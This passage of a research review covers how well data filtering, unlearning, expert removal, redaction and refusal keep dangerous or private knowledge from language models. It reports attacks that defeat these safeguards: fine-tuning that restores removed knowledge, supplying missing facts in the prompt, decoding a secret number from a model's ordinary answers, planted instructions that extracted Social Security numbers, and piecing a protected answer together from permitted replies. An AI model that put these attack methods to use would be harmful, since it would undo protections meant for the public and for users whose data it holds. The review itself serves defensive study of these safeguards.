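The method also tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a model with a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They labelled only half of the training data. With the modules removed, the model predicted text on those subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The figure was 85% for a model trained on filtered data, which still included the unlabelled text.

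Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the method's results were close to those of data filtering at every size. Their attacker had only about half a million tokens of text per subject, and they expect more text would bring back some of the knowledge. Both studies measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task.

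These methods have to be in place from the start of training, but Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They added eight experts to every layer by copying those the router selected much more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training concentrated the hazardous knowledge in the new experts. The researchers then removed those experts and used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

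The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions before and after the fine-tuning without life-science material.

| Model and method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| Experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
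| Experts put back for fine-tuning, then removed | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the experts are put back during fine-tuning and absorb much of what the model relearns. Only the developer can do this, because no one else has the experts. If someone else downloads the public model and fine-tunes it, the row above applies, and much more of the knowledge returns.

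Removing the experts without RMU left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. Fine-tuning the finished public models brought them back to almost exactly those scores. In these two models, ordinary training seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the removal of the experts. Gemma 4 does not fit this pattern, since it scored 70.2% with the experts removed and only 55.7% after RMU and fine-tuning.

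The detached experts would be useful side information for an attacker. Putting them back into the public version of Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a developer who keeps them for approved users has to guard them as carefully as the original model. An attacker without them could still try Hu and colleagues' approach and fine-tune on related biology, which Jin and colleagues deliberately left out of their test.

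## What does data filtering achieve when the user can supply the missing knowledge?

Every method of capability removal tries to turn a trained model into one that never learned the dangerous material. A developer who filters the training data can produce such a model directly. If a text was not used in training, the weights cannot depend on its contents, so removal is complete by Deeb and Roger's definition. Fine-tuning then has nothing to recover, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. No unlearning method can do better than perfect filtering, but real filters miss some documents, and a model may infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

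A model's answers depend on its prompt as well as its weights. A user can paste filtered-out material into the prompt, or let the model find it with a search tool.

### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that because of this, even perfect removal cannot stop a model from performing a forbidden task. In their example, a model knows six simple properties and uses them to define three animals:

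- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the developer forbids all discussion of tigers and perfectly removes the concept from the model. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to recognise zebras. A user can therefore explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" too, but then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

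Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, which means using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to do a new task from a description or a few examples. If M is the original model, M′ the model after removal and x a question about the forbidden subject, ununlearning succeeds when

M′(added text + x) ≈ M(x)

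The text a user adds can be short if the model can work out the rest. In another example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, and a user describes the object by its properties instead. The model still has the chemistry it needs for school essays and may be able to derive the answer from that chemistry.

The paper argues this but reports no experiments. The tiger example makes ununlearning look easy because one sentence defines a tiger completely. Much of experimental science is different, because nobody can deduce from general biology what a particular laboratory measured, so a user would have to supply the result itself. How well filtering works against an informed user therefore depends on how much of the subject can be deduced from the data left after filtering, and on whether the user can obtain the rest.

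### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of specialised and instructional material.

Their filter has two stages. First, software searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. A small classifier then identifies which of the others are about hazardous topics. Because fewer than 10% of documents reach the classifier, it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

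O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only for the weaker of two versions, and only in the last phase of training. Everywhere else, they removed every document that the keyword search flagged.

| Version | Removed from the general text | Removed from the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents | 9.36% of documents |
| Weak filter | 8.42% of documents | 4.96% of documents |

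In the last phase, the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so the keyword search alone probably removes a lot of harmless scientific text. Even so, the models trained on filtered data did about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense as one trained on unfiltered data.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without the missing knowledge, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which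 disrupts a model's activations when it handles harmful material.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers attacked the models. They fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. Filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

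If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens of the general text, and the attacker in this test put back less than 1% of that amount. Much of the removed text was irrelevant to the test, but an attacker with more text might still do considerably better.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data in place of what they had filtered out. They produced it by having a language model rewrite the forget set with incorrect biology. This gave no clear extra protection. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess.

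Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data can make a model easier to provoke into behaving harmfully. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

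### Filtering individual words

A filter that keeps or discards whole documents will make mistakes when a document is mostly harmless but contains a few sentences on a forbidden subject. A model can learn from those few sentences, as OpenAI's early model GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classify each token separately. One version of their method lets the model read the forbidden tokens but does not train it to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank marker. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology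 less than filtering documents did.

They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, filtering out documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and replacing tokens with blanks caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. This means the model trained with blanks predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 as much computation. The slowdown grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

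Fine-tuning a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one, so an attacker would not have to spend 7,000 times as much to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured how hard it is to restore in a separate test, which compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. They counted how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Safeguard | Medical text needed, compared with RMU |
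|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token filtering, forbidden tokens still readable | 3 times as much |
| Token filtering, forbidden tokens blanked out | 13 times as much |

Document filtering did only slightly better than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's study, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage. The studies differ in subject, model size, the safeguard they compared with filtering, and measure of success, so neither ratio is likely to hold in general. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover from any of these safeguards. This relative amount fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

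Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model worse at other subjects.

### Giving the model the missing passage

These measurements all concern what a model knows without help. To test what happens when the user supplies the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the forget set and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested each model twice, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt.

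When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, because they had learned to read from the rest of their training data and the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. It works on hazardous text from any source, so models treated with it did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, and a model with both withstood either attack used alone.

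| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on biology papers | Abstract in the prompt | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Withstands | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Withstands | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Withstands | Withstands | Fails |

Every safeguard failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstract. Fine-tuning probably undoes the circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can read normally. The attacker does not need to teach it any biology, because the abstract contains the answer. If so, the attack may not require much biology text for fine-tuning, since training on Wikipedia was enough to undo circuit breaking in the earlier test.

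People who download an open-weight model can carry out both steps, while a company that keeps the weights private can try to block those steps. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could use a filtered model's ability to read by connecting it to a database of restricted papers for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and giving everyone else the model alone. Other users could still supply their own passages, so the company would also have to check prompts.

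### Does the model help someone who already has the passage?

O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attack may do little harm in practice. If a search tool can find the passage, a person can use the same tool to read it without the model, so the model probably provides limited uplift.

This is convincing for their test questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. A model that answers them correctly gives the forbidden answer, so the safeguard has failed in that sense, but the user has gained almost nothing because they could have answered the questions alone.

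The reply is weaker for tasks that require someone to interpret or combine several sources. Suppose a project depends on understanding ten technical passages correctly. A layperson gets each one right 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the model's help. If mistakes are independent, the chances of getting everything right are

| Passages needed | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
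| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The model explains each passage equally well in both rows, but its contribution rises from 15 percentage points to 49. These figures are invented, and real mistakes are rarely independent. Still, a test with one passage per question tends to underestimate what a model adds to a longer project. The reply also assumes that the user knows what to search for. Someone who doesn't know the technical terms may need help finding the passages as well as understanding them.

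A filtered model may not be able to give that help, because it has lost the background knowledge needed to understand specialist papers. Rathi and Radford's results give this some support. When they asked their filtered models about health, the models repeated medical terms from the question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But these models were very small, and they were given only the question, with no explanatory text. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a missing subject from a few examples that a search tool provides.

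O'Brien and colleagues tested only single passages, so their results do not settle whether filtering helps when the user can supply the missing knowledge. A better test would give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same collection of papers and set a task that no single paper answers. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would protect against users who have the sources but not the expertise to use them. This result would be more valuable than a low score on questions asked without sources, because many of the relevant papers are public.

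### What does attack data cost?

An attacker who wants the model to have the knowledge permanently must still fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so they expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training text. They estimate, based on the $200,000 cost of WMDP, that suitable text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

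This estimate could be too high, because much of WMDP's budget paid experts to write and check questions. An attacker needs only the reading material, and the forget set used in the experiments draws on existing scientific papers. The estimate could also be too low, because a collection that included the dangerous details missing from WMDP might require unpublished knowledge that few people have. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the results of training on it.

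The cost of fine-tuning is also less of a barrier for open-weight models, because only one attacker has to pay it. That person can then publish the fine-tuned model for anyone to download for free.

Filtering creates another source of attack data, because the documents a developer removes form a ready-made collection on the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept the removed documents private.

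### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A user has to find the missing facts in biology, whereas a hacker can often get much of the necessary information by studying the target software. This may help explain why filtering had a modest effect when the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it in October 2026 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters.

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage between initial training and fine-tuning) and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

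The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
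| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another company's open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3, and it can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a weaker goal than making the model harmless. Whether a release meets that goal depends on what attackers already have. Someone who can use DeepSeek's model probably gains little from K3.1 Pro's 81%, at least on tasks like these. The argument would be less reassuring if every developer relied on it, because each release adds to what attackers have when the next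 developer makes its comparison.

General programming skill could account for much of the remaining 81%. To exploit a flaw, the model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it fails, test the theory and try again. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, so Moonshot could not have removed these abilities without ruining the model for its main purpose. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed less specialist knowledge.

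However, K3.1 Pro may also have retained specialist knowledge from before the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, and the company removed security data only from the later stages. Anything K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' training data from the start, so Moonshot's result is not evidence that their approach would fail for hacking.

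K3 shows that a model can be good at programming but poor at hacking. In government tests reported by NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little on the subject. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, missing data held K3 back.

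Data filtering did not hold K3.1 Pro back for long. Although Moonshot had removed the security material from the additional training, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Over the same period, its score on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects rose only from about 56% to 61%. The two scales are not comparable, but the difference makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to better programming. The extra training may have taught the model to persist with long tasks or to use security knowledge it already had, and the filter may have missed some security material. Moonshot could separate these explanations by training a model from scratch without security material and testing it on the same tasks.

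## What can be recovered from text after the sensitive parts are withheld?

Unlike data filtering, which hides material from a model, output redaction hides it from a reader, who can still see the text around the gap and may have other sources. The same redaction can therefore hide far more from one reader than from another.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not pass from person to person. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the National Science Advisory Board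 for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed them.

According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. It had no legal power to enforce this. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes the aim, which was to prevent replication "by those who would seek to do harm". Researchers with a legitimate need would still get the full details.

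The case for redaction is that it delays people who cannot work out the methods themselves, which gives health authorities time to prepare. An objection is that experts can often work out the missing methods. A skilled virologist would still have learned from a redacted paper that the experiment works, and Fouchier had already announced that at a conference. People who could not work out the methods might also have lacked the skill and equipment to use the full paper. Redaction therefore matters most for people who could follow the methods but not devise them, and nobody knew how many such people there were.

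In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The board then read revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation. *One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and one member, Ken Berns, said that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them. The dispute never tested the claim that experts could reconstruct the methods, because neither reason depended on it.

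### What an acquaintance can match

Organisations often prepare text about people for release with software that masks names, addresses and other identifiers. The remaining text may still describe a patient's symptoms, habits or recent job loss, and a colleague or relative may recognise the patient from these details. Researchers can test how much an attacker can recover from the masked text, because they can keep the originals and check the attacker's guesses against them.

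*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker with side information could learn from sanitised text. One of its datasets consists of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions. The attacker has the sanitised collection and knows three facts about one patient. The researchers picked these facts at random from the patient's original record and reworded them. For each fact, software searches the collection for the statement closest in meaning. The attacker chooses the record that matches the most facts, and a language model estimates how much of the original information that record reveals.

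To measure the loss of utility, the researchers had another language model answer the exam questions using the treated descriptions.

| Treatment of the descriptions | Records matched | Information revealed | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for masking identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Removing identifiers and paraphrasing | 70% | 67% | 67% |
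| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Artificial records written by a model trained on the originals | – | 48% | 61% |
| The same, with differential privacy at ε = 1,024 | – | 10% | 42% |
| Removing the description entirely | – | – | 44% |

The 74% figure for the Azure tool compares with 85% for untreated text on the same scale, so the tool removed very little. How well it protected a record depended on which facts the attacker knew. An attacker who knew the first three facts in a record, usually including age, sex and main complaint, found the right record 62% of the time. One who knew the last three, such as laboratory results, found it 82% of the time.

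Differential privacy reduced the leak the most, but the model then answered slightly fewer questions correctly than it did with no description. The formal guarantee was almost meaningless, because ε = 1,024 allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^1,024. The low leakage is an experimental result against this particular attack.

An attacker's knowledge can matter more than how thoroughly a text is redacted. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), Huang, Haffari and colleagues tried to match redacted court documents to 1,268 candidate cases. They varied both the redaction and what the attacker knew about each case.

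| What the attacker has on each case | Correct first guess, direct identifiers masked | Correct first guess, indirect identifiers masked too |
|---|---|---|
| Basic metadata | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Keywords | 97.3% | 87.2% |
| Text of the case | 99.4% | 96.4% |

The extra masking lowered the success rate of an attacker with keywords by only ten percentage points. An attacker with just the metadata usually failed even without the extra masking. The high success rates do not indicate how often an ordinary stranger would succeed, because the researchers chose these documents as an easy test and someone with the text of a case already has much of what the redaction is meant to hide.

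Huang and colleagues also propose a way to state such results as a guarantee. For each document, the publisher calculates a shortlist of people that will contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. The publisher sets the cutoff by running the attack on documents whose subjects it knows. With metadata, the typical shortlist contained all 1,268 cases, and with keywords it contained one. The guarantee holds only for the attacker specified. When the researchers set the cutoff for an attacker with ten blog posts by each author and tested it on an attacker with only one post by each, the shortlist included the right author 83.5% of the time.

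### Ordinary phrases that identify people

An attacker with a search engine can identify people without a list of candidates. Language models with web search have named some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, but nobody outside the company could check every answer. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked models to identify the person in each interview.

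The five best of 15 model configurations each identified 47–48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. An attacker's model can therefore supply side information that the attacker has not looked up.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that masks names, places and similar terms, lowered the attacks' average success rate from 75% to 62%. At least one of 12 attacking configurations still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The tool changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases. A job description, a project and a period of time may together fit only one person, even without a name.

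Replacing such details with false ones reduced the average success rate to 34%. It might have fallen further, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

These people had sought publicity, so the percentages overstate the risk to most interviewees. Wen and Li searched for the participants in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found verified matches for 43, or 3.4%.

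Instructing the attacking models not to identify anyone cut average success to 22%. But 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described the person in detail. One gave a researcher's field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for a reader to search for the name.

A publisher can use the same kind of model to decide what to change. In AURA, the method Li, Wen and Li (2026) present in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, a model with web search first looks for details that could identify the interviewee. Other steps mask those details, write several sets of vaguer replacements and choose the version that reveals least. The researchers tested AURA against three attacking models on 53 real interviews that models had previously re-identified. They paired facts about the interviewee with things the person said, and measured utility by how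 many of these pairs a reader could still recover.

| Treatment | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Pairings still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per token | 4–10 | 59% |

The second method has the same difficulty as k-anonymity, since somebody has to decide in advance which attributes could identify a person. AURA makes a new list of identifying details for each interview, which probably explains most of its privacy advantage. But it can list only the details that its own search finds, so it offers no guarantee against a better search later.

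### Filters on memorised text

Someone who holds the original documents can also search them for distinctive phrases in the redacted version. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) proposes finding every phrase that occurs fewer than k times in the collection and having a language model reword it. Rewording works because the search looks for exact matches. For the same reason, rewording can defeat a filter meant to recognise and block a text.

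Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, including private or copyrighted text. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues proposed comparing a model's output with the training data and blocking exact matches. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) points out that this filter requires access to the training data and misses inexact copies. A single changed word can be enough to get past the filter. Ippolito and colleagues also found substantially more memorised text when they counted close copies as well as exact ones.

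Later research has measured how often models produce these close copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a model the beginning of a passage and estimate the probability that it continues with the original text or something very similar. The probability of a close copy is a sum:

probability of a close copy = sum of the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original

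There are too many terms to calculate them all. For a 50-token continuation and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions differ from the original in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most likely continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the true total.

In one test with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact continuation, and probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two close variants. A filter that blocks only exact copies would allow both variants, which together are more likely than the exact text.

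For another model, OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word, or 2.57% if close copies counted. Some passages had no measurable chance of an exact copy but more than an 85% chance of a close one, which an exact-match filter would not catch.

The attacker in these tests needs the text before the passage. Reproducing a passage also doesn't prove that the model memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the results with similar text that was not in the training data. Chance is a less plausible explanation for very long passages. For example, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from two commercial models that simply complied with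 the request.

A developer could loosen the filter's matching so that it also blocks passages with a few changed words. It would then block more harmless text, and a full paraphrase could still get through. Letting paraphrases through may be acceptable if the aim is to protect an author's wording, but a patient's diagnosis is equally private in any wording. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sander and colleagues that how much text a model has memorised word for word does not necessarily predict whether someone can obtain the information by asking questions.

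### Secrets held in a model's context

A personal assistant may hold passwords, health records and account numbers in its context while it answers unrelated requests. Its developer can instruct it to keep them private, and can also use a filter to check that they never appear in its answers. Fairoze and colleagues investigated whether answers that do not contain a secret number can still reveal it.

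Researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them not to reveal or hint at it. The models refused all 160 direct requests in a preliminary test. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as for lists of random numbers, recipes or short pieces of writing, and trained small language models to guess the secret from the answers. An attacker can produce the training examples by giving the same commercial model secrets the attacker has chosen. For most tests, the researchers used 1,000 secrets with ten answers to each request, and kept a tenth of the secrets for the final test.

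| Secret | Result | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | Whole number recovered every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| Four digits | Whole number recovered 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| Eight digits | 41% of individual digits correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

These are the best results over many combinations of request and decoder. Requests for numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing in this test. The 82% figure comes from a method that recovers one digit at a time and adapts each request to the digits already found. Without this method, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 44%.

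For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoders never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits. But they identified a single-digit secret 99% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano.

#### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that a model avoids the number it has to protect. Suppose a model chooses evenly among the hundred two-digit codes from 00 to 99, but never gives its secret, 47. In a list of 1,000 choices, any other code has about a 0.004% chance of being absent. If 47 is the only one missing, it is almost certainly the secret. Real models favour some numbers even when they have no secret, so the attacker needs the decoder to learn what is normal for that model.

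They define this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model gives the secret number ÷ how often it would by chance)

A suppression score of 1 means the model never gives the number, and 0 means it gives the number as often as it would by chance. Models with more suppression generally leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of that correlation reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it had slightly less suppression.

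Two further experiments support the explanation better. In one, the context contained several numbers of the same length, and the decoder could recover only the protected one. In the other, stronger instructions made the secret easier to recover. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64% of digits right when a long, formal policy protected a two-digit secret, but only 5% when the instruction was a single casual line. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, leaking about as much under every wording.

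In another test, researchers used 178 real user requests and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder given only the remaining text still identified a single-digit secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by guessing. Suppression of the number therefore cannot fully explain the result. The secret had apparently affected the wording as well, so a filter that removed all numbers would not have been enough.

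The evidence for leaks of other kinds of information is weaker. Fairoze and colleagues tried to infer which facts about a user were in Claude Opus 4.6's context from the routine messages it wrote. Their classifier detected 64% of the facts that were present, but it also flagged 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected only 8% of the present facts and flagged 2% of the absent ones. The test covered a single user profile.

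#### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs to know which model the assistant uses and how long the secret is. They also need enough access to the public version of the model to train a decoder, and then some ordinary answers from the assistant that holds the secret. Training cost about $134 for two-digit secrets in Claude Opus 4.6 and about $5,000 for the adaptive attack on four-digit ones. The attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model. An attacker who can also plant instructions in an assistant's input can extract secrets more directly, and Fairoze and colleagues recovered whole Social Security numbers from two models this way.

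The experiments used uniformly random secrets, but people often choose PINs based on dates. Knowing the target's birthday could therefore help an attacker, though the researchers did not test this.

A filter that searches for the secret cannot stop these leaks, because the secret is not in the answer. The developer would have to make the probability of each answer the same whatever the secret is, which resembles the requirement of differential privacy. For a short number, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to give the protected value as often as any other value. They do not know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the possible values. Keeping a secret out of the context until a task needs it would prevent leaks during other tasks, but when an assistant reads someone's email, it is not always possible to predict which parts it will need.

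## Does refusal stop someone who can combine permitted answers?

A model can give away dangerous knowledge without stating it, much as an assistant can reveal a secret number. Even a model that refuses every harmful question still answers harmless ones, and some of those answers may contain parts of what it refused to give. If it also refused the questions that lead to those answers, it would turn away students, doctors and programmers who ask them for ordinary reasons.

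### Forcing an answer and inferring one

Most tests of refusal involve what Glukhov and colleagues call a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, usually with a jailbreak. The attack succeeds if the output belongs to a set of forbidden answers. An inferential adversary instead works out the protected knowledge from permitted outputs.

Suppose a company plans to buy one of eight firms and has told its AI assistant not to reveal which. An employee asks the assistant whether the firm is listed on a stock exchange, whether it is in Europe and whether it makes software. If each answer rules out half of the remaining firms, the employee knows the name after three questions. The assistant never named the firm, so a test for forbidden outputs would not detect the leak. The employee needed some side information to work out the name, namely the list of eight firms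 and a few basic facts about each.

Some jailbreaks also take several messages, but they lead up to a forbidden answer, which an output filter might block. An inferential adversary never needs the model to produce a forbidden answer.

### Measuring what the adversary learns

Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure the change in the adversary's beliefs. From the prior and posterior for the correct answer, they calculate the impermissible information leakage:

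leakage = posterior × log(posterior ÷ prior)

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The logarithm is multiplied by the posterior because the logarithm alone measures only the proportional rise. The logarithm is 2.20 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and also for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But an adversary with a posterior of 0.9 can act on the answer, while one with a posterior of 0.009 has less than one chance in a hundred of being right.

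| Adversary | Prior | Posterior | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure afterwards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 nats |
| Still almost certainly wrong | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 nats |
| Stranger with the shop receipt | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 nats |
| Onlooker with the shop receipt | 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 nats |

By this measure, the receipt showing two digits of a customer's code leaks a hundred times as much to the onlooker as to the stranger.

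Evaluators have to score a set of answers together. In the takeover example, the employee's probability for the right firm rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to 1. The three answers leak 0.17, 0.35 and 0.69 nats when scored one at a time, for a total of 1.21. They leak 2.08 nats when scored together, because the formula then weights the whole rise by the employee's final probability of 1.

A low score can also mislead if the question is one part of a larger task. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is a leak of only 0.09 nats, but such gains can multiply over a longer project, as in the example of the ten technical passages.

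### Questioning a filtered model

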